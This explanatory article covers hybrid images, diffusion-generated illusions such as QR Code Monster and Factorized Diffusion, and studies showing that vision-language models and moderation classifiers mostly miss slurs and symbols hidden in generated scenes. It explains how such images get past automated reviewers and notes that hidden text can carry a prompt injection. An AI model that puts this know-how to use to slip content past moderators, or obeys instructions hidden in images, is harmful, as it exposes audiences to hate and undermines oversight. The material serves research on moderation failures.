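# Images That Show Different Things at Different Scales, and the Reviewers They Fool

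## How one image can show different things near and far

A hybrid image is a single still picture that shows one thing from close up and something else from a distance. The best-known example joins the faces of Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe. Aude Oliva, who studies human and computer vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it for the 31 March 2007 issue of *New Scientist*, according to Open Culture's *Do You See Marilyn Monroe or Albert Einstein in This Photo?* (2015). Up close the picture is a finely drawn Einstein. A few steps back, as Marcott noted in *Albert Einstein Never Looked Prettier*, Monroe appears. People who need glasses often see only Monroe, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Einstein or Marilyn?*

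Both faces are always in the image, and how much of each one the viewer sees depends on distance. This is a practical problem for a reviewer, meaning a person or an automated system that decides whether content is acceptable, because a reviewer often looks once and at one size. The reviewer sees the surface scene, which is what the picture appears to show at first, but may miss the hidden content: text, a symbol or a pattern in the same picture that isn't visible at that size. Hidden content can be large, as with Monroe's face, which fills the frame.

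### Spatial frequency and the eye

In a picture of plain vertical stripes, one light stripe and one dark stripe make a cycle, and the number of cycles in a given width is the spatial frequency. The Fourier transform, a mathematical tool, can rewrite any picture as a sum of stripe patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. The low frequencies in that sum carry coarse structure, such as the broad areas of light and shade in a face. The high frequencies carry fine detail, such as edges, hair and fabric. Blurring is a low-pass filter, which means it keeps the coarse structure and removes the fine detail.

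The effect depends on the difference between two ways of counting cycles. The number of cycles per image stays the same at any size, while cycles per degree depends on how the picture is viewed. A degree is a slice of the viewer's visual field, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. When the viewer steps back, the picture takes up fewer degrees, so the same stripes have a higher frequency in cycles per degree.

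The eye is more sensitive to some of these frequencies than to others. To measure this, researchers lower a pattern's contrast until the viewer can no longer detect it. Sensitivity is one divided by the contrast at that threshold, so a pattern that is just visible at 1% contrast gives a sensitivity of 100. Human sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies, dropping gently towards coarser patterns and sharply towards finer ones. *Beauty and the beholder*, an article on visual preference, puts the average peak at or near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6.

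At the fine end of the curve, patterns become invisible at any contrast. Standard 20/20 vision corresponds to 60 pixels per degree, which is 30 cycles per degree, since a cycle needs one light pixel and one dark one. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, mounted a display on rails and slid it towards and away from 18 people to vary the resolution smoothly. The average limit for black-and-white patterns was higher than the 20/20 standard, at 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles, and some individuals reached 120 pixels per degree.

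### Two pictures in one

A hybrid image exploits that curve by giving each of two pictures its own range of frequencies. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, wrote the recipe as one line:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

I₁ is the picture for the far view and I₂ is the picture for the near view. G₁ and G₂ are low-pass filters, curves that start at 1 for the lowest frequencies and fall towards 0 for the highest. Multiplying a picture by one of these filters scales each frequency by the curve's value at that frequency, so I₁ · G₁ is a blurred version of the first picture. One minus a low-pass filter is a high-pass filter, so I₂ · (1 − G₂) keeps the edges and texture of the second picture and drops its broad shading. H is the sum of these two terms. In the 2007 portrait, the first term comes from a picture of Monroe and the second from a picture of Einstein.

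Laying one photograph over another with transparency does not do this. Both pictures then occupy every frequency, and they stay mixed at any distance.

In *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, Brady and Oliva (2012) calculated how much of an image's coarse and fine components people can detect at each distance. The coarse picture is almost always available, but the fine picture, which becomes available only close up, masks it there. Someone standing very close to the Einstein portrait still receives the Monroe image, as blobs that pass for shadow or noise. Oliva and colleagues report that once one reading dominates, switching to the other by conscious effort becomes almost impossible, and only changing distance works.

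The idea came from experiments on how quickly people recognise a scene. In 1994 Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva proposed, in *From Blobs to Boundary Edges*, that the visual system makes a rough first estimate from coarse blobs and then uses fine edges to refine or reject it. To test this, they combined the coarse blobs of one scene (below 8 cycles per image) with the fine edges of another (above 24). People named the coarse scene when they saw such a picture for 30 milliseconds and the fine one first when they saw it for 150, without noticing that it contained two scenes.

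In 1999, Schyns and Oliva showed people hybrid faces for 50 milliseconds. Those who had to judge the emotion relied on the coarse face, while those who had to judge the gender of the same faces used the coarse and the fine one equally often. So the order in which viewers use coarse and fine detail is not fixed and depends on the question they are trying to answer. In both studies, viewers were unaware of the content they had not used. This is probably the most important finding for anyone who reviews images, because a person who has found one sensible reading gets no signal that another exists.

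What a person saw a moment earlier also affects what they see in a hybrid image. Brady and Oliva had eight people judge hybrid faces, about 11 cm high on a screen, from fixed distances between half a metre and six metres. The same people then walked towards or away from the faces and stopped where both components looked equally strong. Those walking in stopped about where their fixed-distance judgements predicted. Those walking away went about 107 cm past the predicted point, to a distance where, standing still, they had reported the fine face only 23% of the time. With scenes instead of faces, the overshoot fell to 54 cm. The samples are small, though a second experiment with 18 people, in which the faces shrank on a monitor, gave nearly the same figure. A reviewer who looks closely first and then backs away will tend to keep seeing what they saw up close.

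The trick also works in reverse, with the message in the fine detail. Oliva and colleagues made a "private font" that is readable from under a metre away but unreadable from about two metres. An image can also hold more than two pictures. The 2006 paper left that question open, and *Hybrid image of three contents* later examined the case of three.

### A worked example

Suppose a picture 15 cm wide contains two striped patterns, one with 8 cycles across its width and the other with 64. The picture's width in degrees is 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × viewing distance)). Dividing the number of cycles by that width in degrees gives cycles per degree.

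| Viewing distance | Width of the picture | 8-cycle pattern | 64-cycle pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 17.1° | 0.47 cycles per degree | 3.75 cycles per degree |
| 4 m | 2.15° | 3.7 cycles per degree | 29.8 cycles per degree |

At 50 cm the 64-cycle pattern is almost exactly at the peak of human sensitivity. The 8-cycle pattern is well down the gentle slope on the coarse side, visible if it is strong but easy to overlook beneath the finer one. At 4 m the 8-cycle pattern is at the peak, and the 64-cycle pattern is at the limit of 20/20 vision, 30 cycles per degree. The people with the sharpest vision in the study by Ashraf and colleagues could still see it in stark black and white, but the detail in a photograph rarely has that much contrast, and most people would see only grey.

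Now leave the viewer in place and shrink the file instead. Reducing an image to fewer pixels is called downscaling. Because a cycle needs at least two pixels, a row of pixels can carry at most half as many cycles as it has pixels. This is the sampling limit, which engineers name after Harry Nyquist. A copy 64 pixels wide can therefore hold 32 cycles. The 8-cycle pattern survives easily, with eight pixels for each cycle. The 64-cycle pattern would have to fit a light stripe and a dark stripe into every single pixel. If the software averages the brightness within each pixel, every pixel comes out the same middling grey and the pattern is gone. (Software that skips the averaging can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing that attackers have learned to use.)

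The small copy thus resembles the view from 4 m, except that walking up to it does not bring the detail back. Brady and Oliva had this problem in their second experiment. Their smallest hybrids were only 62 pixels across, enough for 31 cycles, while the filter for the fine face reached half strength only at 55 cycles. At that size, the resizing and the monitor, much more than the observers' eyes, were removing the highest frequencies.

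### How an image reaches a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM), such as a chatbot that accepts photographs, takes images and text and answers in text. Many papers call these systems multimodal large language models (MLLMs). Software converts an image file before the VLM processes it, so the model does not work on the image as the user sees it on a screen. The conversion steps are much the same across models.

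*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for one example, Google's Gemma 3. The software cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side. An image encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers, produces a list of numbers for each patch. The model then averages the lists of neighbouring patches until a 16 by 16 grid remains. A final step converts these 256 lists into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language part uses for words. The language part processes them in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question.

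Models differ most in how they resize images. Gemma 3 brings every image to the same size. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of the energy that VLMs use, points out that an original of 224 by 224 pixels therefore yields as many tokens as one of 896 by 896, and that resizing discards any extra resolution. The older LLaVA-1.5 works at 336 by 336 pixels and produces 576 tokens. InternVL3.5 takes 448 by 448 and produces 256, though it can also split a large image into sub-images and encode each separately, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The first version of Alibaba's Qwen models resized everything to 448 by 448, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), but those from Qwen2-VL onwards produce more tokens for larger images. Commercial services set their own size limits.

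The sampling limit is one cycle for every two pixels, so a photograph 4,000 pixels wide can hold up to 2,000 cycles across. Shrunk to 896 pixels, it can hold 448, and at 336 pixels, only 168. Small print that a person could read by zooming in on the original may be gone before the image reaches the encoder.

In a hybrid image, the 64-cycle pattern from the worked example survives at all of these sizes, because only downscaling below 128 pixels would remove it. After ordinary resizing, a model therefore still receives something close to the near view, with all the masking detail intact, whereas a person who steps back four metres no longer sees that detail.

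The patches may favour detail further. At Gemma 3's size, one full cycle of the 64-cycle pattern fits inside a single patch, while one cycle of the 8-cycle pattern spans eight. Each patch therefore contains fine texture, but a large hidden letter appears only in the relation between many patches. Encoders can relate patches to one another through self-attention. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) says this produces tokens that capture both local detail and global structure. The design therefore does not rule out reading the large letter, though testing is needed to show whether models do so.

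### Two views of one file

What the person sees and what the model sees are two different renderings of one file. The presentation view is the image as a screen shows it to a person, and it varies with the size of the screen, the zoom, the distance and the viewer's eyesight. The model view is the resized version that goes to the encoder. Neither view is more real than the other. A person can easily make new views by squinting or leaning back, while a model has only the view it gets unless the software around it prepares another. The two views agree often enough that people tend to assume they match, but either one can show something that the other doesn't.

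In one direction, people read what the machine misses. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, hid digits, English letters and Chinese characters in generated scenes and in textures such as gratings and noise, then asked six VLMs and ten people to read them. The people got 99.0% right in the scenes and 99.5% in the textures. The models, which read between 87% and 98% of the same characters on a plain white background, managed 3% to 5% in the scenes and 1% to 29% in the textures. Larger characters were often harder. In the textures Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4% of the small ones and 1.7% of the large ones, which is what one would expect if coarse structure is the weak point. (Size was not the only thing that varied, since the small characters came in longer strings.)

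Tu and colleagues argue that the model fails because fine background detail draws its attention away from the hidden characters. In a widely used type of encoder, 59.6% of the most-attended area fell on the characters, compared with nearly all of it when the background was plain. Filtering out high frequencies raised the share to 73.7%. Attention maps are only an indirect guide to what a model uses, and the change in accuracy is more persuasive. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 84.0% without retraining when it was given filtered and shrunken copies of the images. The model could already read the characters, but not in the original images. Human participants were also drawn to the background at first, but then squinted or moved back.

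Newer models still have this problem. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) shows four images, derived from a working moderation system, with promotional text that people can read by squinting or shrinking the page. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered, "There is no text in this image."

Conversely, a model can detect things that people miss. Text below the contrast threshold of human vision is invisible to a person at any distance, but its pixel values still differ slightly from their neighbours, and the encoder receives those values as numbers. Aliasing can also put words into the model view that were never in the presentation view. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to alter how a model interprets it, can likewise make the model respond to something people don't see.

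In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) give some direct evidence that models and people differ in both directions. As in the classic human experiment, they showed eight open models noise patterns limited to a narrow band of frequencies and asked whether the image contained a pattern. No model matched the human sensitivity curve in both shape and height. At coarse frequencies, most of the mismatch came from models being less sensitive than people, while at fine frequencies some models were more sensitive. This fits the two failures, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks. The answers shifted with the wording of the question, in some models a great deal. A model also has no viewing distance, so the experimenters had to choose a scale for the "degrees" on its curve (64 pixels to the degree).

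The two failures affect different people. When a machine misses text that people can read, a slur or an advertisement can get past an automated reviewer and reach an audience that reads it easily. A human reviewer would catch it if they changed the view. Human review doesn't help when only the machine can read the text, because the person sees nothing wrong and passes the image on. If the unseen text is an instruction, the model may obey it as if the user had written it, which is called prompt injection. Fixing one failure can also cause the other. Shrinking an image can make large hidden words readable to a model, but it can also create words through aliasing that nobody saw in the original.

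## QR Code Monster: generated scenes that hide words and shapes

On 10 September 2023, a Reddit user called Ugleh posted "Spiral Town – different approach to qr monster", a picture of a medieval village whose sunlit and shadowed walls form a huge spiral. The next day another account copied the picture to X, where it got more than 67,000 likes in four days, according to Know Your Meme's *Spiral Town / AI Spiral Art*. Some admirers were dismayed to learn that software had made it. The investor Paul Graham wrote that, for him, AI art had now passed the Turing test.

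Imitators soon swapped the spiral for words, logos and meme characters. By October, according to the newsletter Read Max, huge numbers of these pictures were circulating and the genre had a name, "Controlism". The effect was old. The Winter Throat's *Spiraling Out* (2023) compares it with *All Is Vanity*, an 1892 drawing by Charles Allan Gilbert in which a woman at her mirror also forms a skull. The imitators of 2023 could produce the effect with a black-and-white template and a free image generator, without the skill and patience Gilbert needed.

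### From scannable codes to hidden words

The "qr monster" in Ugleh's title is QR Code Monster, an add-on for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A group called Monster Labs made it to produce decorative QR codes, and its second version dates from July 2023. A QR code is a grid of black and white squares. A scanner only has to tell dark squares from light ones, and built-in error correction repairs a limited number of mistakes, so a patch of dark foliage can replace a black square. The model card of a later version, *Controlnet QR Code Monster v1 For SDXL*, describes its purpose as making creative codes that still scan, and notes that "Illusions should also work well."

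Apolinário Passos of the AI company Hugging Face told Motherboard that Ugleh had discovered that the tool would accept other black-and-white patterns in place of a QR code.

Hiding a word instead of a QR code reversed the roles of person and machine. *Refining AI Generated QR Code* (Fu, 2023) described the original hobby's goal as an image that looks as little like a QR code as possible to people while a machine still recognises it. A hidden word is meant for people to read, and the vision-language models (VLMs) that Tu and colleagues tested mostly fail to read it. A QR scanner compares patches of light and dark regardless of what they depict, so in that respect it is more like a person squinting than like a VLM.

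### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a generator that makes pictures by removing noise. During training, software mixes a real picture with random noise. Geng, Park and Owens (2024), in *Factorized Diffusion*, write the mixture as:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and α_t is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the step number t grows, so later steps contain more noise and less picture. The network receives the mixture, the step number and a caption, and learns to estimate ε.

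To make a new picture, the software runs this in reverse. It starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes part of that estimate, and repeats until a clean picture remains. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption. If the prompt describes a village, the network tends to treat anything that doesn't fit a village as noise.

Photographs have most of their contrast at low spatial frequencies, while the added noise is equally strong at all frequencies. As the noise increases, it therefore hides fine detail long before it hides the broad areas of light and shade. Generation reverses this process, so the layout usually emerges before the detail.

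### What ControlNet adds

Text prompts are poorly suited to specifying where things should go in an image. ControlNet, the method behind QR Code Monster, lets the user add a conditioning image to show where light, dark or edges should fall. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed it to be trained on limited data. The largest datasets for a specific kind of control held about 100,000 images, some 50,000 times fewer than the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Retraining the whole generator on so few images could erase much of what it had learned.

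So they froze the original generator and trained a copy of part of it. Stable Diffusion's network has an encoder, which condenses the noisy picture, a middle block, and a decoder, which builds the noise estimate. ControlNet copies the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block. For a single block, the combination is:

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ_c ) )

The first term is the frozen block F, with its original parameters Θ, processing its normal input x. The second term is the trainable copy, with parameters Θ_c, processing the same input plus c, a condensed version of the conditioning image. Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers that Zhang and colleagues call zero convolutions, because all their parameters start at zero. The second term is therefore zero when training begins, and the generator behaves exactly as it did without the copy. As the connecting layers' parameters move away from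 zero, the copy affects the output more, without first adding random values to the generator.

During training, the network estimates the noise in a picture with the help of a matching conditioning image, such as a drawing of the picture's edges. Zhang and colleagues blanked half the captions at random, so the copy had to get more of its information from the conditioning image. The network's pictures were high quality throughout training, but for thousands of steps they did not follow the conditioning image. Then they suddenly began to, in one example at step 6,133.

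When the finished system generates an image, the frozen generator and the copy both run at every denoising step. The software adds the copy's outputs to the frozen generator's signals at 13 points on their way into the decoder. The decoder turns the combined signals into one noise estimate, so the software never pastes a finished word onto a finished village.

### Why the pattern ends up in the coarse structure

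ControlNet can follow fine detail in the conditioning image as well as coarse shapes. Zhang and colleagues trained versions that follow thin edge lines, for example. The hidden patterns are coarse mostly because a QR code, a spiral or a word in block capitals consists of large flat areas. QR Code Monster's original purpose, making scannable codes, probably contributes too, because a code scans as long as each square is dark or light enough overall, whatever texture it contains.

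The conditioning image sets the brightness of each area but not what is there. The prompt specifies objects such as houses and streets but rarely the position of every shadow, so the two seldom conflict. A village can have a shaded wall almost anywhere the spiral has to be dark, and the generator adds fine detail such as stones, windows and roof tiles.

The result works much like a hybrid image, although nobody has filtered anything. A word whose strokes are one-sixteenth of the picture's width is about as coarse as the 8-cycle pattern in the worked example, and up close, the stones and tiles mask it as the 64-cycle pattern did. One important difference is that the broad shading in Spiral Town belongs to both readings, not only to the far picture as in a hybrid image. Each dark patch makes sense as the shaded side of a house, so the viewer has even less reason to ask what the patches form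 together.

### Legibility against concealment

A hidden word is legible only if its letters differ from their surroundings by more than the scene's ordinary variation in light and shade. If they differ too much, anyone can read them at first glance. Fu described the same limits for QR codes, which stop scanning if hidden too well and look like ordinary codes if hidden too little. In ControlNet, the balance depends largely on the strength of the copy's contribution to the sum. According to the model card for the later QR Code Monster, increasing the strength makes codes more readable but less creative.

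A user study by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of the trade-off between picture quality and following a guide image, though it tested sketches, not hidden words. People ranked five systems from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on picture quality and on how closely the picture followed the sketch. Increasing the sketch's influence raised an earlier method's score for following the sketch from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its quality score from 3.21 to 2.52. ControlNet did better on both, scoring 4.28 for following the sketch and 4.22 for quality. A better generator can likewise make a hidden pattern more legible without making the surface scene look stranger.

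Words can probably be hidden more thoroughly than QR codes, because people can recognise a familiar word from incomplete letters, whereas a scanner fails once too many squares are wrong. Researchers have kept working on codes, the harder case. *Text2QR* (Wu, 2024) first blends a generated picture with a code into a blueprint, then passes it to ControlNet. *QRBTF* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents another ControlNet generator, trained to hide scannable codes in images.

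### Illusions built on purpose

While hobbyists were adapting a QR tool, researchers were developing ways to make illusions using only written prompts and a standard image generator. These methods don't require a black-and-white template or a specially trained add-on.

*Diffusion Illusions* (Burgert, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts with an arbitrary image and gradually corrects it. The software calculates what a viewer would see in each arrangement, such as upright and upside down. It adds noise to each view and uses a frozen diffusion model to estimate that noise, given the prompt for the view. It then uses the error in the estimate to adjust the image. A later phase generates a target picture for each view and makes the view more like it.

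In one illusion by Burgert and colleagues, four transparent sheets each show an ordinary subject, and stacking them over a light reveals a fifth picture, which can be a QR code or a block of text. A reviewer who checked the four files one at a time would see only harmless pictures. Early versions, which adjusted pixels directly, hid the fifth picture in very fine detail. This made it less noticeable in each sheet, but the illusion failed unless the sheets lined up to the pixel. Burgert and colleagues switched to a smoother way of representing the images so that the illusion would survive printing.

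Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, a paper for the 2024 CVPR computer vision conference, changed the generation process instead. At each step their software transforms the noisy picture into every view, estimates the noise in each view with that view's own prompt, transforms the estimates back and averages them:

ε̃ = (1/N) · Σ vᵢ⁻¹( ε(vᵢ(x_t), yᵢ, t) )

N is the number of views, vᵢ is a transformation such as a flip, vᵢ⁻¹ undoes it, and yᵢ is the prompt for that view. The method produced pictures that show something different when flipped, rotated or rearranged like a jigsaw.

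Geng and colleagues also measured concealment by testing whether CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match captions, could pair each prompt with its view. Instructing the generator to avoid the other view's subject in each view raised the 90th-percentile concealment score from 0.643 to 0.659, but lowered the average score for matching the prompts from 0.255 to 0.24. A dog and a cat, for example, share fur, four legs and a tail, so a generator that avoids everything cat-like also draws a worse dog. The researchers left this option out. Their concealment score is useful for comparing methods, but people may well see things in these pictures that CLIP does not detect.

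The averaging method can't make a hybrid image because it works only for transformations that leave the statistics of the noise unchanged, such as flips and rotations. Blurring removes the fine detail from the noise, so the network receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

*Factorized Diffusion*, a 2024 paper by the same three researchers, gets round this by leaving the noisy picture alone and splitting only the noise estimate. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt for the far view and once with the prompt for the near view. The software then combines the estimates:

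ε̃ = G(ε_far) + [ ε_near − G(ε_near) ]

G is a Gaussian blur. The first term takes the low frequencies from the far prompt's estimate, and the bracketed term takes the high frequencies from the near prompt's. The 2006 recipe for hybrid images has the same form, but it combines two finished pictures, while this method combines noise estimates throughout generation.

The rule works because each denoising step is a weighted sum of the current picture and the noise estimate, x_next = ω·x_t + γ·ε̃, where ω and γ are numbers fixed for that step. Blurring a sum gives the same result as summing the blurred parts, so:

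G(x_next) = ω·G(x_t) + γ·G(ε̃)

The coarse structure of the next picture thus depends directly on the coarse parts of the current picture and the estimate, and the estimate's coarse part comes mainly from the far prompt. The prompts mix a little around the boundary because a Gaussian blur has no sharp cut-off. The boundary's position is another trade-off. Giving the far prompt a wider range of frequencies makes its subject dominate even up close, while a narrower range lets the near subject take over.

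The two readings still influence each other, because the network processes the whole picture each time it makes an estimate. It can turn a shadow required for the far subject into something that fits the near one. With the 2006 method, someone had to find two suitable pictures and align them by hand.

Geng and colleagues asked 77 people to compare eight of the 2006 hybrids with generated versions of the same subjects. They consistently preferred the generated versions for quality and for how clearly they showed each subject. But for questions about the far subject, the researchers shrank the images to make it easier to see, so the test measured how legible that subject was, not how well it was hidden. CLIP scores were more mixed, with the generated version scoring higher for the far subject in only four of the eight pairs. The method also often falls short. Most randomly chosen results were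 passable, a few were excellent and some failed badly.

The same trick works with other ways of splitting a picture. Geng and colleagues made images that change when the colour disappears, as it does to human eyes in dim light, and images that change when motion blurs them. They also made hybrids with three subjects. A reviewer who shrinks or blurs every image could still miss a picture that appears only in black and white.

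The official CVPR 2024 T-shirt has a watercolour of the Seattle skyline that spells "CVPR" when seen from across a room. The designers wanted attendees to miss the letters when they received the shirt and notice them later on other people. The shirt was harmless, but the same difference between how an image looks up close and from a distance lets a slur or an extremist symbol get past a moderator.

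### The "subliminal message" alarm

On 16 September 2023, six days after Spiral Town appeared, an X user called Cocktail Peanut posted an anime-style scene containing the McDonald's logo and warned that people would use AI to control others through subliminal messages. Another user followed with a picture that hid the word "obey". The design magazine Creative Bloq reported the posts but was unconvinced, arguing that Photoshop could already do all this and that AI only made it cheaper and easier.

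The magazine also pointed to the weak record of subliminal advertising. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised cinema sales by flashing "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" too briefly for audiences to notice, but he was later found to have lied about the results. A 2005 Dutch study found that hidden messages could make people favour Lipton Ice, but only if they were already thirsty and the conditions were tightly controlled. In *Laptop Mag*, Rael Hornby cited a 2002 experiment that inserted 24 frames about thirst and Coca-Cola into an episode of *The Simpsons*. Viewers rated themselves about 27% thirstier afterwards, compared with a group that saw the unedited episode. Hornby still thought the images were more fun than menacing.

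These experiments are poor evidence for or against the influence of hidden pictures, because a flashed frame disappears before the viewer can examine it, while a hidden logo stays on the screen and anyone can find it by stepping back. The logo is not subliminal in the sense of being impossible to perceive, although the law may define the term differently. The people raising the alarm also offered no evidence that a hidden logo had led anyone to buy a hamburger, so the sceptics clearly had the better case on mind control.

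Their suggestion that the messages were easy to see was less well supported. Rose (2023) wrote in *AI-Generated ‘Subliminal Messages’ Are Going Viral. Here’s What’s Really Going On* that the messages were typically not very subtle, citing cute cats that spell out "Gay Sex". But a Read Max reader who knew that the pictures there contained words commented that they couldn't make out the words in a picture of kittens (apparently the same image) or in a street scene. Another reader could identify only some of the hidden meme characters and asked for help.

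A few comments prove little, but they fit the experiments by Schyns and Oliva, whose viewers didn't know a second picture was there. People can learn to see these illusions, but the participants who did so well in the study by Tu and colleagues had been told to look for text. A moderator looking at a picture of kittens gets no such instruction. The hidden words can do harm without working subliminally, because once someone reads an insult, it is as insulting as it would be in plain type.

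### Hidden pictures in 2026

*Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) lists several ways to make hidden-image illusions with standard generators, including score distillation (the method of gradual correction in *Diffusion Illusions*), splitting the noise estimate, and manipulating phase, which is the position of the stripes in each frequency. Its own method is designed for speed. Many generators now finish a picture in only a few denoising steps, which leaves less opportunity to reconcile two subjects. The subjects' layouts can diverge, and the result may look like a stiff, unnatural fusion.

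All of these methods require access to the generation process, which a person typing a request into a chatbot doesn't have. Less is known about how reliably the general image generators of 2026 can hide a word from a text request alone. A picture that merely looks like an optical illusion is easier to make than one whose words disappear up close and return at a distance, but only the second kind would cause problems for a moderator.

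In 2023 the complaint about illusions was that advertisers would use them without telling anyone. Passos doubted that brands would secretly hide logos in innocent scenes, but expected advertisements that invited people to look twice or squint. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was using optical illusions to advertise ChatGPT. Foley (2026), in *ChatGPT's optical illusion ads give the wrong message about AI*, criticised the campaign for promoting "the worst aspect of generative AI".

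## Hateful illusions: hidden slurs and symbols in content moderation

Within two months of Spiral Town, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were hiding antisemitic pictures in generated scenes. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) described the practice that November for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which publishes research on how extremists use the internet. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October, some 4chan users used image generators to make a stream of openly antisemitic memes. Hidden versions followed within weeks, containing the Happy Merchant (an antisemitic caricature), Nazi symbols, images of Hitler and slogans such as "It's OK to be white". Cauberghs compares them to an inside joke that most people don't notice until they know to look.

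The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, later found similar pictures on Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok. Its *Propaganda for Fun* reproduces examples, some of which call for violence. In April 2024 a white supremacist group rented three billboards around Detroit for Hitler's birthday, and one showed a mountain range that appears to contain an image of Hitler. The company that sold the space apologised and said the messages were "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters".

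Both reports are collections of examples, so they do not show how common such pictures were or how often platforms removed them. Measuring how often reviewers miss them requires a large set of pictures with known hidden content.

### A third missed at first look

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a set for *Hate in Plain Sight*, a paper for the ICCV computer vision conference. They used ControlNet to hide each of 62 hateful messages in each of 30 ordinary scenes, such as a forest or a desert, which produced 1,860 images. The messages included 23 slurs and slogans and 39 symbols, such as the swastika. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker would have blocked only 3.0% of the images.

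Some attempts did not produce a readable hidden message, so three members of the research team independently checked every image. In the first round, they looked at the original and reported whether they immediately saw one of the 62 messages. In the second, they looked at blurred and zoomed-out versions of the images in which they had seen nothing. They settled each case by majority vote.

| Result | Slurs and slogans | Symbols | Total |
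|---|---|---|---|
| Seen at first look | 248 | 783 | 1,031 |
| Seen only after blurring or zooming out | 356 | 184 | 540 |
| Incomplete or never recognised | 86 | 203 | 289 |
| All images | 690 | 1,170 | 1,860 |

The first two rows make up the dataset of 1,571 hateful illusions, 84.5% of all the images generated. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

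Annotators missed the message at first look in 540 of the 1,571 illusions, about a third. They initially missed 59% of the slurs and slogans and 19% of the symbols, but the researchers generated the two groups slightly differently, so the gap doesn't show that words are easier to hide. A moderator would presumably miss more than the annotators, who knew what to look for and came across each message in up to 30 scenes.

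People could easily reveal many of the hidden messages by blurring the images or viewing them at a smaller size. This worked for 540 of the 829 images that reached the second round.

### Fifteen automated reviewers

Qu and colleagues then gave the 1,571 illusions to six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs. A moderation classifier labels content as acceptable or not, without any conversation. Four were commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The other two, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and Q16, were open-source. Researchers have used Q16 to find unsafe images in training data. Among the VLMs, two of OpenAI's GPT models and two of Google's Gemini models were commercial, and the other five were open-source.

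The researchers asked each VLM to answer yes or no to whether the image contained anything hateful, offensive or inappropriate. They worded the question three ways and averaged the results. The most explicit version said the image was an illusion and told the model to check for disguised letters or symbols. For comparison, the researchers also tested every model on the 62 messages in plain form, without a scene.

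The table gives the percentage of hateful images each model flagged. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a historical record.

| Reviewer | Plain text | Plain symbols | Hidden text | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft Image Moderation | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation | 21.7 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
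| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 20.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4V | 82.6 | 53.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 43.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 82.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| CogVLM | 34.8 | 79.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
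| CogVLM-2 | 39.1 | 17.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

(These figures come from the paper's own tables. Its running text puts the best VLM scores slightly higher, at 3.4% for hidden text and 6% for hidden symbols.)

Some of the low scores have little to do with illusions, since a platform that relied on Omni or Google's service would usually have missed an undisguised swastika too. Omni flagged only one of the 23 plain slurs and slogans and one of the 39 plain symbols. At launch, its image checks covered only violence, self-harm and sexual content, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). A current developer guide from OpenAI still lists hate as a text-only category, in which an image sent without text scores 0. Google's service has no hate category, only adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy, according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content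 (SafeSearch)*.

The models that recognised plain hate provide a better test. Gemini 2 flagged nearly nine in ten of the plain messages but only 3% to 4% of the hidden ones. GPT-4o fell from 100% to between 2% and 3%. (Its perfect score is partly an artefact. The researchers had used GPT-4o to screen the candidate messages and had dropped those that it did not label hateful.)

The VLMs did badly even on the 1,031 images in which people saw the message at once. With these questions, no VLM flagged more than 7.2% of the hidden text or 5.5% of the hidden symbols in those images. Among the 540 fainter illusions, none flagged more than 0.8% of either.

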